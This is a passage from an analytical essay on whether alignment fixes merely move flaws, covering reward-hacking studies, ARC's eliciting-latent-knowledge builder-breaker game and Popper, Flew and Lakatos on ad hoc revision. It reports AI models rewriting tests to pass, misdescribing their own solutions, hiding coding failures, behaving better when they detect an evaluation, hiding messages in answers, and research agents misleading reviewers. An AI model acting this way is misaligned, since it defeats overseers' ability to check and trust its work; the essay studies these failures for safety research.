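Cederborg says nobody noticed the problem for over a decade, which is true counting from Bostrom's 2009 proposal, though the parliamentary version of CEV dates from 2016, so its flaw went unnoticed for about seven years. The lottery did little harm in Bostrom's setting, because few moral theories imply that other moral theories should suffer. But among billions of people, some will want others to suffer. The same rules became dangerous in the new setting, so earlier thinking about the model was a poor guide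 to its new use.

The obvious fix does move the flaw, because if delegates stop assuming a lottery, any solid majority, however narrow, can do whatever it likes to everyone else. Cederborg suggests a broader rule, under which the AI would ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI taking it into account. This would remove the fanatics' threat and every other threat of the same kind. The rule would still need a careful definition of "concern", because a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment is good for a heretic's soul.

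### What the complaint assumes

A patch-resistant problem may still have a solution. Early AI researchers tried to express everyday reasoning in formal logic and had trouble with cases like a burglar alarm. A ringing alarm suggests a burglar, unless you learn that there has just been an earthquake. The researchers invented increasingly complicated logics to handle such exceptions, but more kept appearing. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, later handled these cases compactly. The failed patches were good evidence against the logical approach, but not against the possibility of a better one. Calling a problem patch-resistant is therefore a judgement about the solutions people know at the time.

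Christiano replied differently in the comments under Arbital's article on unblocked strategies. He agreed that maximising some quantity and adding ad hoc penalties for bad solutions "looks totally doomed". He took this as a reason not to build such systems, and expected most reasonable researchers to be working on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's alternative, an AI that acts as its overseers would approve, would turn out to be the same kind of maximiser once somebody worked out the details.

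Today's language models give Christiano's side some support. They learn from human writing roughly what people mean by happiness, so a model asked to cheer people up doesn't need a list of forbidden drugs. Even Arbital's article accepts that an AI with a complete grasp of "low-value" could follow an instruction to avoid low-value plans. But a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, which brings back a search for high-scoring plans.

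### Whether fixes for reward hacking generalise

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting a test so that broken code passes. It is common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Developers have tried many fixes, and their results can help show whether repairs remove a flaw or only move it.

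Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Arbital's story in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They gave a language model the text of a regulation and rewarded it for plans that scored well in a simulation. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the rules, and any later plan that broke a patch received no reward. The researchers based 32 simulations on real regulations with the historical fixes removed, and the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that those fixes had closed.

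The researchers continued five of these simulations for 100 rounds. The model kept finding loopholes to the end, although its highest scores mostly came early. Its later plans often repeated the same trick in more compliant-sounding language, because many patches had restricted a plan's wording and not its mechanism. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on the total number the model found.

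These results fit the complaint well, but the experiment was designed in a way that meets Arbital's conditions. The model earned its reward by searching a rich set of plans for a high score. Liu and colleagues warn that they tested only a few defences, in a simplified world with an AI judge.

Broader fixes have done better. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to cheat on coding tasks by supplying its own test function. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under the prompt used in training, and in 53.6% under a prompt that banned cheating. The researchers then changed the training to penalise any output that the original model, in its ordinary role, would rarely have produced. The penalty wasn't specific to this exploit, yet it suppressed cheating under all the prompts and kept the gains in accuracy. Holding the whole model closer to its starting point also reduced cheating,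 but mostly by preventing it from learning anything useful.

Developers can also act before the habit forms. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that removing cheating examples from a small model's initial training data kept its cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* describes a more general method from OpenAI, which adds a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. According to gentic.news, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone improved its results on tests of reward hacking. A patch that covered only the cases in its training data would not have improved those reward hacking results.

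A fix can also look broader than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models that become broadly malicious after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Mixing in harmless training data seemed to fix this. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards, or telling the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable, also left misbehaviour that similar cues could trigger. All three fixes reduced misbehaviour even when the trigger was present, so they were worth having, but a developer who relied on the ordinary questions would have thought the problem was gone.

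Other developers leave the model's tendencies alone and repair the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an AI agent to attack its training tasks. The agent found many exploits that an earlier clean-up had missed, and the developers repeated the process until it found none. This is good practice, but by Schneier's law it shows only that this attacker could find no more exploits. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave coding agents very long tasks, and in 132 of 1,300 runs the agents submitted work containing a clear attempt to fool the checks. The checks caught all 132, though the researchers could count only the attempts they had identified.

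The newest models cheat far less on some tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Yet Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that OpenAI's own tests found Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't make clear which model it was compared with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

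Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a similarly mixed record. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran it for a couple of days on honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. It cheated on almost none of them. In the few cases the grader flagged, the model had misdescribed its own solutions, though the flags at first looked like grader errors. It also exploited a weakness in an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which had cheated on the honeypots about three times as often. Anthropic had therefore greatly reduced one kind of cheating without moving it elsewhere, and other kinds stayed about as common as before.

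Even that improvement may be smaller than it looks. On one honeypot where Fable 5.2 did cheat, telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The same statement barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57% to 53%. Some of the near-zero results may occur because the model detects that the task is a honeypot.

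## The defence of revision as the normal way to work on an unsolved problem

People who design alignment proposals usually expect them to fail. Nobody has solved alignment, so they propose something, work out how it would go wrong and use what they learn in the next attempt. Christiano, whose capability amplification proposal Yudkowsky criticised in 2018, made this an explicit method in *My research methodology* (2021).

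### Christiano's method

Christiano wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He thinks of a training algorithm that might avoid this, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces such an AI anyway. If he can, he changes or replaces the algorithm and tries again. He also rejects an algorithm if the resulting AI couldn't compete with AI trained without regard to safety.

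Christiano begins with an AI that predicts what its cameras will see after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan that should get the best rating. In his failure story, the AI finds a plan that hacks the cameras and shows people something nicer than the truth. He therefore adds AI assistants to help people examine each plan, as in amplification and debate. The assistants fail if the AI learned how the world works through a search so large that they can't divide it into pieces and repeat it.

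His next algorithm, imitative generalisation, looks for a model of the world that people can understand and use, with their assistants' help, to make the same predictions themselves. To find a case where it fails, Christiano imagined a model that simulates every atom. The model would predict the videos without any information about which atoms make up a person, so nothing in the search would favour including that information. He then noticed that this case was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. But a simpler model that was alien to people would cause the same problem, so he kept the objection and went back to work on the algorithm.

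A failure story doesn't have to be likely. In the comments, Christiano told Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't. He uses this low standard because he wants an algorithm that works whatever future AI is like. The standard also saves time, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail takes less work than finding out how it would behave in practice.

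He tries to break whole classes of algorithms at once. He says imitative generalisation is quite vague and stands for a family of algorithms. If he finds a story in which the whole family fails, he doesn't have to repair one member and then find the same fault in the next. If he can't find such a story, he fills in more detail, which makes a fault easier to find. A proposal can start vague, but it has to become precise before he counts it as a success.

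The method succeeds if it produces a precise algorithm that nobody can tell a failure story about, which engineers would then build and test. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that looks this good at 25–50%. He would also count a general explanation of why every algorithm fails as a success, since it would show what makes alignment hard. He doesn't expect a proof of safety even for the best algorithm, only good arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a fault. By Schneier's law, those years would be much stronger evidence if the people looking for faults were not the designers.

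### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applied the method to a single problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. They imagine an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. The vault's controls are too complicated for people to follow, so the AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and picks the one whose predicted video people like best. That video might show a diamond because the diamond is safe, or because the AI's actions would replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

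The AI must in some sense represent which of these will happen, because it needed that information to predict the video. The developers want to train an extra part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The work proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a possible world where that training produces a bad one. The builder may argue that this world is impossible. To win, the breaker must show that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question whose correct answer the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues accept even unlikely worlds as counterexamples, because they fear a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards and leave no time to invent another.

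The builder's opening strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people know what happened, and hope that it will also be honest in hard ones. The breaker points out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" takes what the AI knows about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is the case the developers wanted a reporter for. If people mislabelled any of the training examples, the human simulator would score higher, because it would copy their mistakes.

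The builder now needs training cases in which an observer is wrong and somebody else knows the truth. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would get this case wrong. One that simulates an extremely thorough person would check all 100 and get it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

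So the builder uses AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent. The breaker replies that training a neural network may be a much more efficient way to learn about the world than doing science. Teaching people everything the AI had learned would then be impractical. The builder turns to imitative generalisation, which would search directly for the best model of the world that people could use. The breaker answers that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people who adopted it would no longer know how to say whether the diamond was there.

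These exchanges narrowed the problem considerably, from how to stop an AI from hiding things to how to translate between two descriptions of the world when people understand only one of them and the translation can't take much computation. Christiano and colleagues also concluded that better training data would not be enough, since some bad reporter could still get a perfect score on every data set they tried. They then looked for a penalty that would make the human simulator score worse than the direct translator.

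| Penalise a reporter that | Why this might favour honesty | The breaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| is complicated | translating needs only a dictionary, while simulating needs a whole model of human reasoning | if the AI is large enough, the dictionary is longer than the model |
| takes a long time to compute | the AI has already worked out the truth, so the translator can look it up | simulating a person may also be quick, if the training questions are easy to reason about |
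| relies on the AI's final prediction of the video | the AI works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the video | once a robber has hacked the camera, people's belief is settled, even if he hasn't yet decided to steal |
| would work with many different AIs | a dictionary fits only one | a simulator can check which AI it belongs to and talk nonsense with any other |
| gives inconsistent answers across similar situations | a simulator treats each situation separately | a bad reporter can learn to keep its false answers consistent |

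Christiano and colleagues found the penalty on computing time more promising than any earlier proposal, because they couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would make honest answers the quickest to compute.

### What counted as progress

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to submit strategies. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample on a published list. A strategy could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. Whenever ARC added a counterexample to the list, later entries had to handle that one too.

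This rule addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about capability amplification, because an entrant had to name one strategy and defend it against the whole list. ARC also limited vagueness by requiring entrants to describe a version of their idea precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it. The exception was that entrants could submit a broad idea if they added their own counterexample showing why the whole category failed.

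The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in early 2022, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered.

One popular proposal rewarded the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as predicting what the cameras would see next. Honest answers should help, but the reporter could also help by hiding information in its choice of words while telling people whatever they already believed. ARC thought that this trick would practically always be available, so it gave proposals that allowed it only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the trick by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The breaker then had to suppose that the reporter carried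 its message by inventing facts that no observation settled, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted that as an additional assumption about the world and awarded these proposals prizes.

Judges can't always tell whether a counterexample is new. Several entrants proposed penalizing reporters that read too much of the AI's internal state. The counterexample to one version was technically different from one already on the list but had an identical structure, and the Alignment Research Center was unsure whether such proposals deserved a prize. It acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly inconsistent standards. The rule also doesn't measure how far anyone is from a solution. A builder could force the breaker to find a hundred new counterexamples and still be no closer, if the breaker can always find another.

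### Breakers as partners

Abram Demski, who won one of the prizes, sees the builder and the breaker as partners. Both want to know which proposals are worth pursuing, but the builder tries not to miss a good plan, while the breaker tries not to accept a bad one. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical fault, that usually suggests the general idea is plausible enough to be worth stating more carefully.

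Demski also warns against reading a breaker's story as a forecast. A breaker who describes AI systems seizing control of their own reward signals is saying only that training with rewards can't rule this out, though someone new to this literature could easily conclude that researchers are confident it will happen. Demski thinks the game also works for a builder who claims only that a plan will probably succeed. If such a builder considers a counterexample improbable, he has to state the assumption that makes it improbable, which the breaker can then attack.

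One commenter thought that people seldom play this way. Instead, they treat each speculative danger as a reason to drop a simple approach, and after enough rounds they are working on contorted schemes for problems that may never arise. The commenter suspected, for example, that an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds would start to care about diamonds long before it understood its own training in any detail. Experiments could test this, but a breaker might persuade people to give up on ordinary training before anyone ran them.

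Demski replied that running the experiment is a good move for the builder. But he admitted a bias against such evidence, because he doubted that testing today's systems could teach anyone much about very capable ones. The commenter accepted that the complaint was about how people play the game rather than the game itself. They still disagreed about whether a large network would contain the dangerous tendency from the start.

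This exchange complicates the charge that builders never give up. Under worst-case rules, a builder has to abandon a strategy as soon as someone describes one consistent way it could fail, however unlikely, so builders may give up too early on strategies that would work in practice. Anyone deciding whether to use such a strategy would need to know how likely the counterexample is, which the worst-case game doesn't measure.

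### When to give up

The method makes it easy to drop a strategy but has no rule for when to drop the whole project. Each time the breaker wins, the builder has to propose something else, with no limit on the number of rounds. Christiano and colleagues would consider the search over if they found a test case that defeated every algorithm they could think of and made them doubt that the problem had a solution. Whether a test case meets that standard depends on how many algorithms they can think of and how easily they come to doubt.

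Christiano's record with amplification shows how long this can take. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Shah recalled that by about 2016 people had raised the hard case of translation by people who each know only one of the two languages. He thought Christiano's later objection was mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same point, and asked what had changed. Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he still hoped that something like it would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed a fundamentally new ingredient. He had moved to more applied work in the meantime, which slowed him down. He added that there is no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

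Outsiders had trouble following this. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that Christiano had published an objection to amplification while saying he was no more pessimistic about it than before, then published a different algorithm a month later. Christiano explained that the objection restated hard cases he had described a year and a half earlier. He had been revising his views in response to criticism, but more slowly in public than in private, so a critic could easily have attacked a version he no longer believed in.

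Forecasts with dates give outsiders something more definite to check. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better what makes it difficult. A follow-up from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, returned to the same example of a diamond and cameras. As of 2026, ARC still has no solution, and its approach has changed a great deal.

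Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes ARC's current plan, which is to explain how a neural network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour, use the explanations to predict what it will do in new situations, and train it using those predictions. The plan depends on every regularity in a computation having a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely, and on the explanation being not much harder to find than the regularity, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks.

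The original counterexample is still a problem for this plan. Christiano hopes to ask how likely it is that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and expects the answer to jump when an AI starts trying to take over. He acknowledges that this wouldn't work on an AI that could also fool the investigators. He has ideas for that case but calls them far from bulletproof.

The new plan includes conditions for giving it up. Christiano calls it a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. He also says ARC is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. Critics can hold him to both statements, which is more than they can do under the rules of the builder–breaker game.

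### Revising against measurements

Builders and breakers have to argue about AI systems that don't exist yet. But when today's models already misbehave, researchers can repeatedly revise a method and measure the result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, carried out mostly by AI agents at Anthropic.

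The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any benchmark data. Before each run they had to write a short paper describing the method, which the system froze so that nobody could adjust the reasoning to fit the result. A monitor checked the code against the paper and had to check it again after any edit.

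Three to five benchmarks supplied the score for each kind of misbehaviour. For a single benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the n-th root, so that a fix fitted to only some of the benchmarks would score 0. An agent that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

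| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | states what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
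| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores alone could mean that the agents had merely learned to satisfy the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents and never told them it existed. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The one for prompt injection, for example, tested the model as an agent using tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

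The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a test that had played no part in the choice. For this they used Petri, a program that generates scenarios and questions a model over several turns. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

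The agents mostly refined known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single published approach. Their methods became more complicated and scored higher as each run went on, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones did little or no better. Some of the additions were probably unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven failures that the humans worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is better evidence for revision than for the agents' ability, although picking the best of many noisy scores also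 inflates the agents' results.

The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became the reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

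### Why unseen tests help, and what they miss

A fix that answers only known objections is unlikely to pass an unseen test. In the invented proposal, 12 of the 60 faults have been patched. If each patch covers only the fault that prompted it, and a critic tests ten faults drawn at random from all 60, the proposal has less than one chance in a billion of passing. A broader fix that covers 57 of the 60 would pass about 57% of the time. The test is therefore very good at exposing narrow patches but often misses the last few faults.

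Real critics can't draw at random from all the faults, because they know only some of them. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. Lying under pressure is a different fault from lying because someone told the model to, and success in fixing the first is little evidence of success in fixing the second. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

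The tests can also miss damage to other abilities. The agents had to preserve the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but the check would usually detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed.

A hidden test stops being hidden once somebody revises a method in response to its results. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on Petri, and the comparison also used Petri, so this result is weaker evidence than the main experiment, where nobody had used Petri to design or select a method.

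A new objection can serve as a hidden test of a written proposal. ARC published a list of objections in advance, so answering those showed only that entrants had prepared for them. ARC then applied a harder test by looking for new counterexamples to the finished proposals, and it found one for most of the main families of entries. A proposal that survived many such attacks unchanged would deserve far more confidence than one that needed a new patch for each. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar demand of revised scientific theories.

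A benchmark can't replace these arguments in the diamond case. Writing a test requires knowing the right answers, but the reporter is meant for situations where people can't tell whether the diamond is there. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of the hard-to-supervise work their experiment leaves out. They chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and without such a measure their agents had nothing to improve against.

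## How philosophers of science separate sound revisions from ad hoc ones

Scientists also revise theories after failed tests, and philosophers have long argued about which revisions are legitimate. They call a revision ad hoc if it removes a known objection but adds nothing new that anyone could test. They developed their criteria using examples from physics, theology and geometry, but critics can also apply them to alignment proposals.

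### Popper's rule

Karl Popper held that a theory belongs to science only if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he considered the objection that a scientist can always escape the contradiction by adding a hypothesis, changing a definition, distrusting the experimenter or finding fault with whoever applied the theory. Popper agreed that logic alone can't prevent this. He proposed that scientists decide not to do it, and wrote rules to specify what that decision involves.

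Popper's rule is that an added hypothesis must make the theory more testable, which means the theory must forbid more than it did before. Because the revised theory has to permit the observation that refuted the old one, it must make up for this by forbidding something the old theory allowed.

Astronomers made a sound revision in the nineteenth century, when Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. They supposed this only to save the theory, but it gave them a new prediction of where a planet should be. In 1846 they looked there and found Neptune. *Lakatos, Imre (1922–1974)*, an encyclopedia article, contrasts this success with Philip Gosse's defence of the belief that God created the world in 4004 BC. Fossils seemed to show that the world was far older, so Gosse supposed that God had created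 the fossils too, a claim that no fossil could count against.

Popper allowed scientists to change a definition if the change was useful, but they then had to re-examine the whole theory "as if it were new". He also forbade them to change how they used a word without saying so. The designer who read "important" narrowly for one critic and broadly for another broke this rule.

The rule has exceptions and isn't always easy to apply. A scientist may attribute a single unrepeatable result to error, even though this doesn't make the theory more testable. Popper himself misjudged the hypothesis that moving objects contract, which Lorentz and Fitzgerald had suggested mainly to explain the unexpected result of an experiment by Michelson and Morley. He used it as an example of a bad hypothesis and wrote that it had no testable consequences, then admitted in a later footnote that he was wrong. He still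 thought it less testable than Einstein's special relativity, and concluded that hypotheses can be ad hoc to different degrees.

### The gardener nobody can detect

The philosopher Antony Flew described how a claim can gradually lose its content. Two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers grow among the weeds, and one believes that a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer now says that the gardener has no scent and doesn't feel shocks. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

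In his essay on religious belief, which appears in Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification*, Flew calls this process "death by a thousand qualifications". He doesn't object to every qualification. He says people usually stop while part of the original claim survives, but they can also give away the whole claim without noticing. A critic therefore has to check what remains of the claim rather than count the qualifications. According to *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, Flew did this by asking believers what would have to happen to disprove the existence or the love of God.

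A designer could make an alignment claim untestable in the same way. Suppose he says that his training method makes an AI honest. When the AI lies in a test, he explains that it is honest only about questions it understands. When it lies about a question it plainly understands, he explains that the method works only in situations similar to those in training. The claim could still be useful if he can say before a test which situations are similar. But if he counts a situation as similar only when the AI told the truth in it, no lie could count against the method.

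### Judging a series of theories

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought Popper was too quick to give up refuted theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus, who argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun. If he was right, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838 because it was too small for earlier instruments. Astronomers who treated the missing shift as a refutation would have abandoned a theory that was right on this point.

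Lakatos judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central ideas. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change one of the other assumptions behind the prediction. Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and at least some of these predictions come true. *Science as Successful Prediction* quotes his phrase for what a new theory needs, "corroborated excess empirical content". A programme is degenerating if its new versions only explain away known facts, or if its new predictions keep failing.

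The requirement that some predictions come true goes beyond Popper's rule. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, as they had with Neptune. The second proposal was as testable as the first, so it satisfied Popper's rule, but nobody found the planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the orbit.

By then astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades, so on Lakatos's original definition Einstein had not predicted anything new. This seemed wrong, because explaining the orbit was one of the theory's most impressive successes. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar suggested that a known fact should count as new if the theory wasn't designed to explain it, and Lakatos accepted the change. The same idea is useful for alignment proposals. If a revision also answers an old objection that the designer wasn't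 trying to answer, that is some evidence that it fixed an underlying problem and not just a symptom. Outsiders may find it hard to know what the designer was trying to answer, unless the designer wrote it down at the time.

Many alignment proposals concern systems that nobody can build yet, so they make few predictions that anyone can check. Lakatos faced a similar difficulty in assessing the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to work out how far evidence supports a scientific theory. Carnap's project was mathematical and predicted no observations, so Lakatos looked at which problems it was solving. Carnap had begun with real scientific theories, but each solution raised further problems, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted that researchers may solve a different problem from the one they started with, provided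 it is at least as interesting. He called the work degenerating if they were solving only problems they had created themselves.

Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's competition ran this risk. They had to stop the reporter from hiding messages in its answers, a problem that arose only because they had rewarded it for helping a second AI. Solving a problem that their own approach created only returns the designers to where they started, though that doesn't make the approach worthless.

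### Repairing Euler's formula

Lakatos examined revisions most closely in a case from geometry. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) imagines a teacher and some very able pupils discussing a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. According to the formula, V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

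The teacher offers a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy devised in 1811. For a cube it goes as follows:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so the total is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces to divide it into triangles. Every diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10).
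3. Remove the triangles one by one in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a vertex. Neither changes the total. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

The argument seems to work for any polyhedron, but the pupils find solids that break the formula.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
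| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cube with a square hole drilled through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

One pupil responds by redefining a polyhedron as a surface, not a solid, so that the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. To exclude the picture frame, he adds that through any point in space there must be a plane that cuts a true polyhedron in a single polygon. Any plane through the frame's opening cuts it in two polygons. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Real mathematicians did it too, including de Jonquières, who defended the formula with both arguments in about 1890. Another pupil proposes, as a joke, to define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample to the formula would then be possible,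 just as no evidence could count against the existence of Flew's gardener.

A second response is to keep the definition and restrict the formula. One pupil says that it holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. This excludes the hollow cube and the frame, but not the cube with a smaller cube on top, whose total is 3. Restricting the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes, works better. The formula is true for all of those, but also for many others. An L-shaped block isn't convex, yet 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even the drilled cube, which has a tunnel, satisfies the formula.

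The teacher prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. Neither the picture frame nor the hollow cube will stretch flat with one face removed. Cauchy had assumed, without saying so, that every polyhedron would, and the teacher makes this assumption a condition of the theorem. The cube with a smaller cube on top meets this condition, so the proof must contain another false assumption, which is in step 2. The top of the large cube is a ring-shaped face around the small one, and a line from the inner square to the outer square adds an edge without dividing the face. The teacher therefore adds a second condition, that any diagonal across a face must divide it.

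The pupils learned nothing about solids by redefining "polyhedron". Restricting the formula to convex polyhedra gave them a true theorem but didn't explain why the formula fails for some other solids. Finding the hidden assumptions explained these failures and showed the pupils where to look for more, such as in solids with ring-shaped faces. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) adds that the search led to a class of solids worth studying for its own sake, those equivalent to a sphere.

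Knowing the causes also explains the drilled cube. Its tunnel lowers the total by 2, and its two ring-shaped faces raise it by 1 each. For solids like those in the table, mathematicians can now write

V − E + F = 2 + r − 2t + 2c

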